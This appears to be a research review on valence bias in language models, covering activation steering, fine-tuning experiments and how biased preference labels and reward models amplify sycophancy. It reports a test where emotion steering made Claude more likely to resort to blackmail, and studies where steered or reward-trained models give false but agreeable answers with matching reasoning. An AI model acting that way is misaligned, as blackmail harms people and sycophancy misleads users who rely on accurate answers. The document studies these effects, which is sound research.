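| Model | Word axis: correlation of positions | Word axis: similarity of directions | Alphabet axis: correlation of positions | Alphabet axis: similarity of directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 3B | 0.991 | 0.617 | 0.999 | 0.804 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.873 | 0.327 | 0.947 | 0.521 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.992 | 0.684 | 0.989 | 0.660 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.985 | 0.555 | 0.741 | 0.382 |
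| Gemma 2 9B | 0.993 | 0.677 | 0.950 | 0.511 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 0.964 | 0.556 | 0.995 | 0.640 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 0.861 | 0.473 | 0.994 | 0.526 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 0.950 | 0.595 | 0.988 | 0.606 |

All the similarities are far higher than unrelated directions would give, so the axes overlap in every model, though they are not identical. All eight models date from 2024.

### Steering the answer and the reasoning

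Lu and colleagues next steered the models along the opinion axis:

$$h \leftarrow h + aV$$

Here h stands for the activations at one layer, V for the direction and a for the strength of the push. Qwen2.5-14B wrote out its reasoning and then answered 30 yes-or-no factual questions, such as whether more than 20% of Americans have passports. Without steering, it got 83% right. In the statistical model that Lu and colleagues fitted to the results, the strongest push towards the wrong answer divided the odds of a correct answer by about 400, which would lower accuracy from 83% to about 1%.

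The reasoning usually changed to fit the answer. When steering made the model accept that "ice" comes before "house" in the alphabet, it wrote that "i" comes before "h". On a question about frogs and toads, it stressed their differences when steered towards "no" and their biological relationship when steered towards "yes". In other cases, the reasoning was correct but the answer contradicted it. The frog example is the most worrying for a user, because a biased selection of facts is harder to spot than a false statement about the alphabet. Claude's reasoning about the giraffes' spots shifted similarly without any steering.

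The model also wrote short arguments about 30 controversial statements, including "Aliens have visited Earth." An AI judge classed 67% of its arguments as sound under the strongest push towards opposition, but 37% under the strongest push towards support. Some of the statements were conspiracy theories or pseudoscience, so there may have been few sound arguments for them.

On the factual questions, steering more strongly away from the truth made all eight models produce more reasoning that was false but consistent with the answer. The alphabet test covered only four of the models because the other four got too many answers wrong even without steering.

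These results show what happens when someone moves the model's activations far along the axis. Lu and colleagues chose the widest range of strengths over which the model's average support kept rising. They did not measure how far the name of a disliked technology moves the activations on its own, and that distance could be tiny by comparison.

### Goodness or agreement?

The axis may encode agreement rather than goodness. In the tasks that Lu and colleagues used to find their axes, the favourable answer was always affirmative: "support", "positive" or "right". Steering also moved the model's factual answers between "yes" and "no", but nobody had sorted the questions by whether "yes" was good news, so a signal for agreement alone would have produced the same result.

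The alphabet axis doesn't track truth very well either. In seven of the eight models, a statement's position on the axis predicted the model's own answer better than it predicted the correct one. Gemma 2 9B got only 51% of these statements right, about the same as guessing. On a measure where 0.5 is chance and 1.00 is perfect, position scored 1.00 at separating the statements the model called "right" from those it called "wrong", but only 0.71 at separating true statements from false ones. Lu and colleagues accept this, and chose the word "assent" for the model's agreement with a claim, whether or not the claim is true.

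Agreement can't explain all the effects of steering. Steering changed the model's choice between words such as "correct" and "incorrect" even in a prompt of filler characters, which contained no claim to agree with. It had no detectable effect on choices between words such as "apple" and "banana". It also changed whether the model called a news headline positive, which is different from agreeing with the headline. The axis may encode something like a favourable verdict, which covers both approval and agreement.

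Asking a question in both its positive and negative forms can show whether steering changes a model's judgment or only its tendency to say "yes". In *The Value Axis*, Jiang, Kauvar and Lindsey (2026) studied a different direction, which tracks whether Qwen3-8B seems to be succeeding at its task. Steering along it made the model more likely to say "yes" when asked if its answer to a mathematics problem would be correct, and less likely to say "yes" when asked if the answer would be incorrect. That direction therefore affects the model's confidence and not just its use of the word "yes". Lu and colleagues did not include a reversed question in their tasks.

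*Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) found that a direction that separates true from false statements in a model's early layers can swap the two when the statements contain "not", though this problem disappears in the middle layers. *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks* (2025) found that truth directions from different kinds of task mostly have little in common, which seems to contradict the idea of a single axis.

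Both findings could be right if a model assesses different kinds of fact in different ways and combines the results only just before giving a verdict. Opinions and facts would then share the last step but not the weighing of evidence. Sharing that step would not by itself cause valence leakage, because the model could use it for one question at a time. Leakage occurs only if the valence of the thing judged reaches that step when the question is about something else.

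### Moral content in ratings of grammar

Cho, Li and Leshinskaya (2026), in *Value Entanglement*, found that moral content can affect how language models rate grammar, even without anyone manipulating the models. They wrote 17 sentences about deeds ranging from very immoral to very moral, and made four versions of each with different numbers of grammatical errors. People's ratings of grammar had almost no correlation (0.05) with how moral the deeds were. The correlation was 0.37 for Qwen2.5 72B and 0.40 for Google's Gemma 3 27B. On a scale from −10 to 10, the smaller Qwen2.5 7B rated the grammar of a flawless sentence about abandoning one's children at −3.77, and that of a flawless sentence about paying for clean water at 9.29.

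This is valence leakage, since how wicked a deed is has no bearing on whether a sentence about it is grammatical. Rare wording is unlikely to be the cause, because the link remained after Cho and colleagues adjusted for how predictable each sentence was to the model. But the link was nearly absent in some newer models, including Qwen3 32B (0.04) and OpenAI's GPT-5.4 nano (0.09).

Ratings of economic value showed larger effects, but these are harder to interpret. Cho and colleagues added a watch, clock or other object of known price to each scene and asked models to rate the economic value. GPT-5.4 nano's ratings correlated at 0.61 with the object's price and 0.46 with how moral the deed was. However, the models had to rate whole sentences, so a rating could reasonably include the economic value of the deed itself, such as donating a kidney.

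To find the cause, Cho and colleagues located a direction for morality by comparing activations for 48 good deeds and 48 bad ones. They reversed each sentence's position along it while the model gave its ratings. In Qwen2.5 7B, this raised the correlation between rated value and actual price from 0.20 to as much as 0.55, depending on the layer, and made grammar ratings more accurate. This is better evidence about ordinary valence than Lu and colleagues' steering, because the signal Cho and colleagues reversed came from the text itself.

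### Valence in representations of emotion

Moral goodness is only one kind of valence, since a technology can also seem frightening, hopeful or disgusting. In *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026), Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues at Anthropic looked for such signals in Claude Sonnet 4.5. They collected stories about characters who felt one of 171 emotions. To find a direction for each emotion, they took the model's average activations for that emotion's stories and subtracted the average for all the others. The main component of these directions correlated at 0.81 with people's ratings of how pleasant the emotions are. The philosopher Iwan Williams describes this work in *Do bots feel bad?* (2026), a review of the evidence for valence in language models.

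Facts can legitimately shift a model's activations along the valence component. When a user mentioned taking a painkiller, the activations shifted as the dose rose from safe to dangerous. A correlation between valence and a factual answer may therefore only mean that the model represents bad news as bad.

Sofroniew and colleagues also steered Claude with single emotions. Steering it toward "desperation", for example, made it more likely to resort to blackmail in a test. But as Williams points out, they never steered along the valence component, so their work can't show whether valence changes factual judgments.

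Other models contain similar components. *Where Do Models Find Happiness?* (Van der Ben, Baur and colleagues, 2026) repeated the analysis on two small open models and found peak correlations of 0.76 and 0.83 with human ratings, but did not steer either model. The direction that best matched valence also changed considerably from one layer to the next, so the term "a single valence axis" may be misleading even within one model.

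*Negative Before Positive* (Venkatesh, 2026) reports that in three models with 1 to 3 billion parameters, bad news had its largest effect in early layers and good news in middle or later ones. This may be partly because single words such as "rejected" are enough to identify bad news.

### Fear and damaged buildings

Steering a model with fear can change its judgment of danger. *FearCaut-Qwen* (Zhou, 2026) tested a 7-billion-parameter model that reads photographs of buildings after earthquakes and labels each building green, yellow or red, where red means unsafe. The test included 65 buildings, of which 37 were unsafe, but the model labelled only 10 of these red. Zhou derived a direction for fear from unrelated pictures, after filtering out scenes of disaster and damage. Steering the model with this direction raised the number of correct red labels from 10 to 28.

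The model needed less evidence to choose red, but it had not become better at recognising damage. Judging by Zhou's figures, false alarms rose from none to 10 among the 28 other buildings. When Zhou steered the model only while it described the photographs, and not when it later chose a label, 94% of the effect remained, so fear seems to have changed how the model read the evidence.

A tendency to agree can't explain this result, because the model chose between labels rather than between "yes" and "no". General valence doesn't explain it well either, because a direction for happiness should then have made buildings seem safer, but it had no significant effect. Fear is also closely tied to danger, so the fear direction may have carried the idea of a threat and not just a bad impression.

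Williams proposes a broader test, based on research showing that people and animals in a bad state tend to read ambiguous signs pessimistically. The experimenter would collect ambiguous cases that a model reads favourably about half the time, then steer the model along a possible valence direction. More favourable readings after positive steering would suggest that the direction works somewhat like a mood. Williams warns that the model might instead be playing a character in a good or bad mood. The difference matters for whether models have anything like feelings, but a biased reading of a drug trial would be equally wrong either way.

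### An experiment that could decide

The model would also have to keep associating the valence with the technology until the question arrives. Berg and Kaiser (2026), in *Language Models Act on Hidden Valence*, showed that models can do this. They had models read descriptions of two meaningless "zones" and steered them along a positive or negative direction only during the passages about one zone. They then switched the steering off and asked which zone the model preferred. In five of seven models, positive steering made the model choose that zone more often, although the text was the same in every condition. It also changed predictions of what another person would choose, as if the model had stored the valence as a property of the zone. But valence ought to affect preferences, and the experiment did not test whether it also affects factual judgments.

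An experimenter could put the names of about 60 technologies, drugs and policies into neutral sentences, such as "The next chapter is about nuclear power", and measure where each name falls on the valence-assent axis. These sentences contain no question, so the model isn't preparing a "yes" that could affect the position. The experimenter would then compare the positions with the model's ratings of the same items in separate conversations. If the model rates wind power much higher than fracking but the two names fall in the same place, the axis is probably not how its attitude to a technology biases its judgment of unrelated facts.

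The model would then read a report with conflicting measurements, such as those of a power plant's emissions. Half of the questions would ask whether the plant kept within its legal limit and half whether it exceeded the limit, so "yes" would be the favourable answer only half the time. While the model reads the technology's name, the experimenter would shift the activations from the typical position of a disliked technology to that of a liked one, which keeps the shift to a realistic size. The experimenter would stop steering before the report and the question, so the steering couldn't directly affect the answer.

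Let F be the resulting change in the probability of "yes" when "yes" is favourable, and U the change when it is unfavourable. If the axis encodes only agreement, both should rise equally. If it encodes only goodness, F should rise and U should fall by the same amount. A mixture can be split into two parts:

$$\text{agreement} = \frac{F + U}{2} \qquad \text{valence} = \frac{F - U}{2}$$

If F were +10 percentage points and U were −4, for example, agreement would account for 3 points and valence for 7. The text is identical throughout, so it could not justify either change.

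The experiment would need random directions of the same strength as a control, because any disturbance might change some answers. It would also need a positive control, which is a question whose answer valence should affect, such as whether the technology is good overall.

As a last step, the experimenter could use real names and, instead of adding valence, move the disliked ones to the middle of the axis, then check whether the model's answers about them became more accurate. An improvement would show that the bias normally acts through this axis. A lack of improvement would not rule out leakage, because a model can hold the same information in several places. In *A Shared Valence Axis Across Modern LLMs and Human EEG* (2026), removing a valence direction from a small Qwen model's activations only lowered a simple classifier's score at telling positive from negative film reviews from 0.909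 to 0.907.

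## How one-sided writing in the training text can link separate facts

Supporters of a technology tend to write that it is safe and useful, while opponents tend to write that it is dangerous and useless. In pretraining, a language model predicts such text better if it can infer which side the writer is on, because that helps it predict many of the writer's other claims, including claims about separate matters. The model's judgments of risk and benefit could therefore be linked by the way people write, even if nothing inside the model resembles a feeling.

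### A worked example

Suppose, with made-up numbers, that supporters write half of the documents about a technology and opponents write the other half. Every document claims that the risk is high or low and that the benefit is high or low. Supporters claim high risk 10% of the time and high benefit 90% of the time, and opponents do the reverse. Within each side the two claims are independent, so a supporter who admits to a high risk is as likely as any other supporter to claim a high benefit. Across all the documents, the claims combine as follows:

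| | Claims high benefit | Claims low benefit |
|---|---|---|
| Claims high risk | 9% | 41% |
| Claims low risk | 41% | 9% |

Half of the documents claim high risk and half claim high benefit. If the two claims were unrelated, 25% of the documents would make both, but only 9% do. The correlation is the difference between these figures divided by the variance of each claim, which is 0.5 × 0.5:

$$\frac{0.09 - 0.25}{0.25} = -0.64$$

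A model that has just read a claim of high risk should put the chance that the writer is an opponent at 90%. The chance that the same document claims a high benefit is then

$$0.9 \times 0.1 + 0.1 \times 0.9 = 0.18$$

Before the claim about risk, the probability of the second claim was 50%. Training rewards a model for learning the link between the two claims, because a model that ignored the first could only guess the second at even odds.

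The writer's side is a common cause, in Reichenbach's sense, of the claims about risk and benefit. It screens off one claim from the other, which means that once the writer's side is known, neither claim helps predict the other. If a document opens with the name of a campaign group that opposes the technology, the chance that it will claim high benefit is 10%, and it stays 10% after the document claims high risk.

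The 18% figure is a correct forecast of what this writer will claim next. But the model makes an error if it gives the same answer when a user mentions a risk and asks how useful the technology really is. The claims in this example depend only on which side the writer is on, so they are not evidence about the technology itself.

### Why a neutral question may hide the link

Without a clue about which side the text takes, the model in the example would put the chances of high benefit and high risk at 50% each, so someone who asked about them neutrally in separate conversations would see nothing wrong.

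A single loaded word can be enough of a clue to the writer's side. Opponents of genetically modified crops sometimes call them "Frankenfood". Suppose that this word appears in 60% of opponents' documents and in 20% of supporters' documents, where they quote it to complain about it. After reading it, the model should put the chance that the writer is an opponent at 75%. The chance that the writer claims a high risk then rises from 50% to 70%, and the chance that the writer claims a high benefit falls from 50% to 30%, even though the word carries no information about allergies or crop yields.

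Comparing several technologies can reveal the link even when the questions are neutral. If opponents write 80% of the documents about one technology and 20% of those about another, the chance of a claim of high benefit is 26% for the first and 74% for the second, and the chances for high risk are reversed. A model that repeated these proportions would make errors about risk and benefit that are correlated across technologies.

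Real writing about a technology can also be very one-sided. In *AI as We Describe It*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) analysed 21,773 news articles, press releases, videos and Reddit posts about language models in health, published from December 2022 to December 2024. The tone was mostly positive and became more positive over time. Risks got little coverage, especially on TikTok and Reddit, and that coverage was usually only about the quality of the models' information.

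The correlation between the two claims is weaker when most writers agree. If supporters wrote 95% of the documents in the example, it would be only about −0.25, because there would be few opponents to create it. But a model that repeated the average claim would give high benefit a probability of 86% and high risk a probability of 14%, whatever the truth. If the technology were risky and of little use, both estimates would be too favourable, and a test that measured only the link between them could miss much of this bias.

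### Training on one subject and asking about another

Researchers can look for this kind of spread by fine-tuning a model, which means training it further on a small set of chosen texts, and then asking it about subjects that the texts don't cover. In *Generalization to Political Beliefs from Fine-Tuning on Sports Team Preferences*, Terry (2026) fine-tuned one copy of Alibaba's Qwen2.5-32B on 98 examples in which the model names a team from a coastal US state as its favourite, and another copy on 99 examples with teams from the American South. Terry expected the first copy to become more liberal and the second more conservative, in line with the politics that people associate with each region.

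That didn't happen. Both copies changed their answers to nine political questions in similar ways, with no clear lean to the left or right. The original model almost always rated its support for gay marriage at 9 out of 9, while both copies occasionally gave 1. The copies often rated their support for ICE, the US immigration enforcement agency, at 0, where the original gave 5.

This result contradicts what we would expect if a model infers a side and then adopts the rest of that side's views. It was a hard test, though, because a favourite team is a weak clue to anyone's politics, and several Southern states, such as Florida and South Carolina, are also on the coast, so the two lists may not have clearly signalled different sides. The training had also damaged the models. When Terry asked the coastal copy to explain a rating of 9 for abortion, one reply was "Shafts of anxiety drive taco ingredient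 selection". The questions were about degrees of support, or how big a problem climate change is, so the experiment measured attitudes rather than factual judgment.

*Social Priors* (Kumar, Eilender and Anderson, 2026) used far more text with a much clearer message. The researchers had a model write four sets of 12,358 news articles, forum threads, policy briefs and other documents about how people use AI assistants. The sets shared the same outlines, names and tasks, and differed only in the main motive they gave users. Most people used AI to help others in one set and to exploit others in another, while the third set described legitimate self-interest and the fourth simply getting a task done. The researchers trained three copies of Qwen3-32B on each set and repeated the work with OLMo 3.1 32B, a fully open model.

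The training changed the copies' beliefs about users to match the documents, and it also changed their views of the wider world. On scales from 0 to 5, OLMo rated how good the world is at 2.8 after the helpful documents and 2.1 after the exploitative ones, and how safe it is at 2.5 and 1.4. Qwen's ratings changed in the same directions. The copies' ratings of AI companies also differed, although the documents weren't about AI companies. On a scale from −2 to +2, where 0 means that AI companies behave as ethically as companies in general, the original Qwen model rated them 0.03. The rating was 0.65 after the helpful documents and −1.33 after the exploitative ones.

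Much of this could be legitimate inference from false premises. If most people really used AI to exploit others, the world would be less safe than it seemed, and the companies selling the tools would look worse. There is also no correct answer to how good the world is, so a rating of it can't be checked. These results therefore show that training on one subject can change broad attitudes, but they aren't evidence of valence leakage.

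Even when the exploitative documents made up only 1% of the training text and ordinary web pages the rest, the model endorsed their account of users 64% of the time, compared with 13% after training on web pages alone. The 64% figure measures only agreement with the documents' claim, not the wider beliefs. Ordinary web pages also probably contain little that contradicts that claim, whereas real writing about nuclear power includes both sides.

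### General mood or a particular belief

Exploitation is unpleasant to read about, so the exploitative documents might have had their effect simply because they were negative. To check, Kumar and colleagues trained two more copies of each model on emotional stories, using about 8,500 per copy. One set described good luck and the other bad luck, such as a late frost that killed every bud in a vineyard, and no one was to blame in either set. An AI judge rated the tone of the good-luck stories at about +1.6 and the bad-luck stories at about −1.7, on a scale from −2 to +2.

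Neither set had much effect on Qwen's beliefs about AI users. When the copies described the person behind a request for advice, 36% of the descriptions from the copies trained on exploitation mentioned manipulation or something similar, compared with 4% after training on the bad-luck stories. In a game where it could send up to $10 to another player, who might return some of the proceeds, the bad-luck copy sent about $2.50, compared with $3.50 for the original model. It still predicted getting as much back as the original did. The pictures in Zheng's investment game likewise changed models' choices much more than their stated probabilities.

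This is good evidence that general negativity doesn't explain the main results, although each luck set had only one training run per model. It is weaker evidence about contested technologies, because the bad-luck stories were negative about frost and illness, not AI users, whereas a model that has read many attacks on fracking has learned to associate negativity with fracking itself. A fair test would need training text that is positive or negative about the thing the model later judges.

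In *Training language models on first-person reactions can instil the beliefs behind them*, Wu, Li and colleagues (2026) separated valence from content in another way. They started from a theory in clinical psychology that a core belief about oneself shapes how a person reacts, copes and explains events. They wrote roughly 343 short reactions to everyday events, such as a late bus, for each of six beliefs: being worthless, unlovable or incapable, and the three opposites. The reactions almost never named the belief. They then trained each of ten open models, ranging from 1.7 to 70 billion parameters, on one set at a time.

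The models then answered kinds of questions that the training hadn't covered, such as why an event had happened, by choosing among six replies, one for each belief. They picked the reply that matched the trained belief 14 to 24 percentage points more often than before training, when the average was 16.7%. The belief's valence (whether it was positive or negative) spread to these answers, but the models also learned something more specific. The trained belief made up 46% to 52% of the choices among the three beliefs with the same valence, compared with the 33% expected if only valence had spread. In a statistical model of the changes, valence alone explained 30% of the variation, and adding the particular belief raised this to 40%.

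This resembles inferring a writer's side. A few hundred complaints about buses are evidence of what kind of person makes them, and the models adopted other views that such a person would hold. The effect was strongest when the reactions appeared as the model's own replies. In Llama 3.1 8B, one of the smaller models, the increase was 22 points for the model's own replies, 16.5 points when the same sentences were presented as another person's thoughts, and 11 points when they were examples on a therapy worksheet. Pretraining text is mainly other people's words, so the lower figures are probably a better guide to its effect.

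The shift also depended on the prompt. During training, the prompt described the models as an ordinary person talking with a counsellor. With a standard assistant prompt or no prompt, 44% to 88% of the shift remained. A test in a neutral setting would therefore have detected the belief but underestimated its strength.

### Did any factual answers change?

In a control test by Wu and colleagues, changing models' beliefs about themselves mostly did not affect their factual accuracy. On 200 ordinary factual questions, copies of Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 4 E4B with negative beliefs about themselves scored within 2.5 points of copies with the opposite beliefs. The negative copies of Qwen3-8B scored 1.5 to 5.5 points lower than their counterparts.

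But the training changed whether the models used that knowledge. Wu and colleagues added the option "I don't know" to 817 multiple-choice questions. They compared models trained on the reactions of someone who feels incapable with models trained on the opposite belief. On questions that both could answer correctly without the option, the first group chose it 2.7 to 5.6 times as often. For Qwen3-8B, the average probability of choosing it was 20% after the first kind of training and 4% after the second. A model that had learned to dislike a drug might likewise decline to give the drug's success rate, even if it could state the rate correctly. A test that scored this refusal as a wrong answer would make the model look ignorant, while excluding the refusal would hide the bias.

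Accuracy did change on one kind of question with a correct answer. On questions about social situations, rewritten in the first person, it was 4 to 18 points lower with a negative belief about oneself than with the opposite belief. But these questions are about how people feel and behave towards the speaker, so the speaker's belief about themselves is relevant to the answers.

Only one of the four fine-tuning experiments concerned technologies, and it measured forecasts. For *Bioalignment*, Northen and Wang (2026) wrote 50 engineering problems, each with three biological and three synthetic sources of ideas. For the problem of making a material stronger than carbon fibre, one biological source was the club of the mantis shrimp and one synthetic source was a computer simulation of atoms. Models estimated the probability that each source would lead to something better than the best existing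 solution. The score is the average probability for the biological sources minus the average for the synthetic ones.

Northen and Wang then fine-tuned two small models on scientific articles that they had selected for their emphasis on biological solutions.

| Model | Training text | Score before | Score after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | About 5.5 million tokens (pieces of words) | −0.141 | −0.009 | +0.132 |
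| Qwen2.5 3B | About 0.5 million tokens | −0.111 | −0.057 | +0.054 |

Scores on five standard tests of knowledge and reasoning changed by less than 2.5 percentage points. Both changes in the table are statistically significant across the 50 problems, but the significance calculation doesn't account for chance differences between training runs. In a longer run with Llama, the score varied between −0.052 and +0.063 after the first 200 steps, so Qwen's smaller change could be partly due to when training stopped.

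A probability of success is closer to a factual judgment than a rating of support is. But nobody knows the correct probabilities, and the articles were full of real evidence that biological approaches can work. A model that raised its estimates after training on them may have learned something true, or it may have raised them too far because the articles left out the failures. Neither would be valence leakage, because the training text was about the same thing that the models judged.

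The same prompts also asked for the probability that each approach would fail unexpectedly within 20 years. The answers would be a better test, because they would show whether articles about success had also made biological technology seem safer to the model. Northen and Wang report no results for this question, but they have released the prompts, code and trained models, so others could easily check. A fall in the estimated chance of failure still wouldn't prove that articles about success alone had this effect, since some of the articles may have discussed durability.

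### The missing experiment

Nobody appears to have trained a model on praise or criticism of an invented technology and then asked it about properties that the training text never mentioned. The experiment is worth trying because Betley and colleagues found that models' existing preferences can shift their numerical estimates, and the fine-tuning experiments show that a modest amount of text can change a model's attitudes. We don't know whether an attitude acquired this way also changes unrelated factual answers.

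An experimenter could invent 30 technologies, among them a household water filter, and write matched documents about each, as Kumar and colleagues did. The documents about the filter would cover only its noise and appearance. In one version the writers love it and in the other they can't stand it, and neither version mentions how much electricity it uses. One copy of a model would read praise for 15 of the technologies and criticism of the other 15, and a second copy would read the reverse. Both copies would then estimate the unmentioned property of each technology. The average effect is

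$$\bar{D} = \frac{1}{30}\sum_{j=1}^{30}\left(J_j^{\text{praised}} - J_j^{\text{criticised}}\right)$$

where J is the estimate for technology j, converted to a common scale on which higher is better. Each copy reads as much praise as criticism, so general gloom, or the kind of incoherence that Terry found, should affect both sides of the comparison about equally.

As in the example of the food preservative, some of the difference could be a legitimate inference about the manufacturer. The experimenter should therefore ask each question twice, once without further information and once with a report of several conflicting measurements of the filter's electricity use. If the copies still differed when given the report, the difference would be much harder to justify. Because of Wu and colleagues' result, the experimenter should also record "I don't know" answers separately and then require a number.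 As a positive control, the experimenter should check that the copies differ in how much they like the filter.

The test should also vary the wording of the question. If the link depends on cues about which side a text takes, a question written in the style of the filter's critics should produce a larger difference than a neutral one. Another version could put the praise or criticism in the prompt instead of the training text. *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs* (2024) describes a similar test, in which the prompt presents one attribute of an asset as good or bad and the model rates a separate attribute from 1 to 7. Comparing the two versions would show whether an impression from training affects the model's answers in the same way as one from the prompt.

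Even a clear difference wouldn't show that one-sided writing had created the link, since the model would already have been trained on a large part of the web. Testing that would take a second experiment, ideally with small models trained from scratch, one on each of two sets of documents about invented technologies. In each set, half the documents would claim high risk and half would claim high benefit. In the first set, as in the worked example, only 9% of the documents would make both claims. In the second, the experimenter would shuffle the claims among the documents so that 25% made both. The experimenter would then tell each model that a new technology is risky and ask it to estimate the benefit. If the model trained on the first set gave the lower estimate, the cause would be how the claims were combined within documents, because each claim was equally common in both sets.

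## How preference labels and reward models can pass the bias on

Raters who supply preference labels may have feelings about the subject of an answer. Suppose a rater who dislikes nuclear power compares two answers about its carbon emissions. Answer A correctly states that they are low, and answer B states that they are high. If the rater picks B because of that dislike, the label enters the training data without the reason for it.

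### From an attitude to a reward

Reward models commonly learn from such choices through the Bradley-Terry formula, in which the probability that a rater prefers A to B depends only on the difference between their rewards:

$$P(\text{A over B}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

If two answers have equal rewards, the formula gives each a 50% probability of being chosen. If one leads by 1, its probability is 73%. *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024) gives the training loss for each label as −log P, where P is the formula's probability for the rater's actual choice. Training reduces this loss by raising the chosen answer's reward relative to the rejected one's, whatever the rater's reason for the choice.

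Now suppose, with made-up numbers, that the rater's choices follow this reward:

$$r = \text{accuracy} + w \times \text{agreement}$$

An answer's reward is its accuracy plus w times its agreement with the rater's attitude, where w is the weight the rater gives to agreement. Accuracy is 1 for a true answer and 0 for a false one. Agreement is +1 if the answer suits the rater's attitude and −1 if it doesn't. A true but unwelcome answer therefore has a reward of 1 − w, and a false but welcome one has a reward of w. The difference is 1 − 2w, so the rater chooses the false answer more often once w exceeds 0.5. When w is 0.7, the rater chooses the true answer only 40% of the time.

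The same rater will look excellent on questions where the accurate answer is unfavourable to nuclear power, such as those about the construction costs of recent Western plants. The rater welcomes that answer, so its lead over the false one is 1 + 2w.

| Weight on agreement | Chance of choosing the accurate answer when it is unwelcome | Chance of choosing the accurate answer when it is welcome |
|---|---|---|
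| 0 | 73% | 73% |
| 0.3 | 60% | 83% |
| 0.5 | 50% | 88% |
| 0.7 | 40% | 92% |

When the two kinds of question are equally common, a rater with a weight of 0.7 picks the accurate answer 66% of the time, compared with 73% for a rater with no attitude to the technology. A developer who checked only overall accuracy could easily attribute the difference to carelessness.

A single reward doesn't show how much of it comes from accuracy and how much from agreement. At a weight of 0.7 on agreement, a false but welcome answer has a reward of 0.7, and so does an answer with no slant that is 70% accurate. You can separate the two terms by comparing questions where the accurate answer is welcome with questions where it is unwelcome, as in the earlier example of an AI judge's accuracy scores. The accurate answer's lead over the false one is 2.4 when it is welcome and −0.4 when it is unwelcome. The difference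 is 2.8, and a quarter of that is the weight on agreement, 0.7.

Recruiting raters with opposite attitudes only partly solves the problem. If half the raters dislike nuclear power and half like it equally strongly, 66% of them will choose the accurate answer about emissions. A reward model fitted to these labels will score that answer higher, but by 0.66 instead of 1, so it will reward accuracy less than it should. Adding raters doesn't help if they all have the same bias. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) points out that the conditions under which people label answers can also shift many raters' choices in the same direction.

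### From a reward to an answer

In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) worked out what happens when developers train a language model on a biased reward. RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, is the usual name for this training, and sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with a user who is wrong. In the ideal case, training changes the probability π of each answer y as follows:

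$$\pi_{\text{new}}(y) \propto \pi_{\text{old}}(y)\, e^{\beta r(y)}$$

Here β measures how hard the training pushes towards high rewards. In the emissions example, the false answer's reward is 0.4 higher than the true answer's. If β is 5, training multiplies the odds of the false answer by e², or about 7.4. A model that used to give the false answer 20% of the time would now give it 65% of the time, but one that used to give it 1% of the time would now give it 7% of the time. This kind of bias should therefore do most damage on facts the model was already unsure about.

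Shapira and colleagues tested public reward models on factual questions to which a user had suggested a wrong answer. For each prompt, a language model wrote 64 replies that endorsed the mistake and 64 that corrected it. On roughly 30% to 40% of the prompts, the replies that endorsed the mistake had a higher average reward. The researchers also sampled several new replies to each prompt and kept the one with the highest reward. Sampling more replies increased agreement with the mistake on that 30% to 40% of prompts and reduced it on the rest.

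These questions have correct answers, so the result concerns facts, but the cue is a user's opinion, not how good or bad the thing being judged seems. The reward model may also not have known the right answer to some of the prompts.

Shapira and colleagues conjecture that raters may favour answers that match their own beliefs, as the rater who dislikes nuclear power does. If so, the bias should be worst when the same person writes the prompt and rates the replies. They did not test this.

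### What raters reward

Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo found in *Human Feedback Is Not Gold Standard* (2023) that raters' overall impressions can affect their judgments of fact. They asked crowdworkers to mark factual errors and nine other faults in language models' answers. The same models had written some of the answers for a different prompt, so these were off topic but no more likely to be false. The workers still marked them as factually wrong more often, even though they had been told to judge factual accuracy in absolute terms.

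Hosking and colleagues suspect that the workers formed a bad first impression that influenced their other judgments. That would be a halo effect on a judgment of fact. Some workers may just have been confused, since a description of the wrong kettle looks false to someone expecting the right one.

Hosking and colleagues also told models to answer either cautiously or assertively, and the researchers checked 300 of the answers for errors. The crowdworkers missed more factual errors in the assertive answers. They reported more errors in cautious answers than in ordinary ones, although the researchers found fewer errors in the cautious answers. When another group of workers gave overall scores, a refusal to answer lowered the score far more than a factual error did.

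Reward models have a similar weakness. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, tested five of them, including the leader of a well-known ranking. When the correct answer began with "I'm not entirely sure", the models' accuracy at choosing it over a wrong answer fell by an average of 22.6%. All five also gave wrong answers higher rewards without this opening than with it. These results show that something other than truth can decide a choice between a true answer and a false one, though the factor tested here was the answer's confidence rather than the valence of its subject.

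#### Ratings on several attributes

For *HelpSteer2*, Wang, Dong and colleagues (2024) had about 1,000 people in the United States score chatbot answers from 0 to 4 on five attributes. Helpfulness correlated at 0.943 with correctness, 0.498 with coherence, 0.18 with complexity and 0.06 with verbosity. Wang and colleagues suggest that factual accuracy mattered more to helpfulness because nearly all the answers were coherent.

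If that is right, raters mostly reward accuracy. The same project collected direct preferences between pairs of answers, and these correlated at 0.90 with the difference in helpfulness scores. But a strong halo effect could also produce the 0.943 correlation, because the same people scored both attributes. A rater who misses a factual mistake will also overrate the answer's helpfulness, which is reasonable if they believe the answer is correct. Without an independent check of the facts, we can't use the correlation to tell these explanations apart.

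The low figures for complexity and verbosity don't rule out a halo either. Neither attribute is clearly good or bad, so a favourable impression gives a rater no reason to score either one higher. Coherence is clearly good, but its average was 3.64 out of 4, so its scores had little room to vary with a rater's overall impression.

When raters gave two answers the same helpfulness score, they still consistently preferred one of them in 45.5% of cases. They may have noticed finer differences in quality, or liked one answer better for other reasons.

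#### What people want and what they reward

Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, compared people's stated priorities with their ratings of models' answers. They used data from late 2023, in which 1,396 people rated 29,347 answers by 21 models from 1 to 100. Before rating any answers, the participants gave being "factual and informative" an average importance of 88.7 out of 100, almost the highest of the seven qualities in the analysis.

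Among answers to the same prompt, those one standard deviation longer scored 5.56 points higher. Lists and headings were associated with 1.93 more points, and language typical of refusals and disclaimers with 2.14 fewer. The link with length was 1.68 points stronger in conversations about controversial topics. People also tended to see longer answers as more factual and informative. Longer answers may be more informative because they have room for more information, but nobody checked whether the answers were true.

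Participants who cared more about a quality gave higher ratings to models that other people perceived as strong on it. But their priorities did little to predict how much they rewarded length, so a developer can't rule out such influences by asking raters whether they put accuracy first.

#### Whether raters prefer agreement
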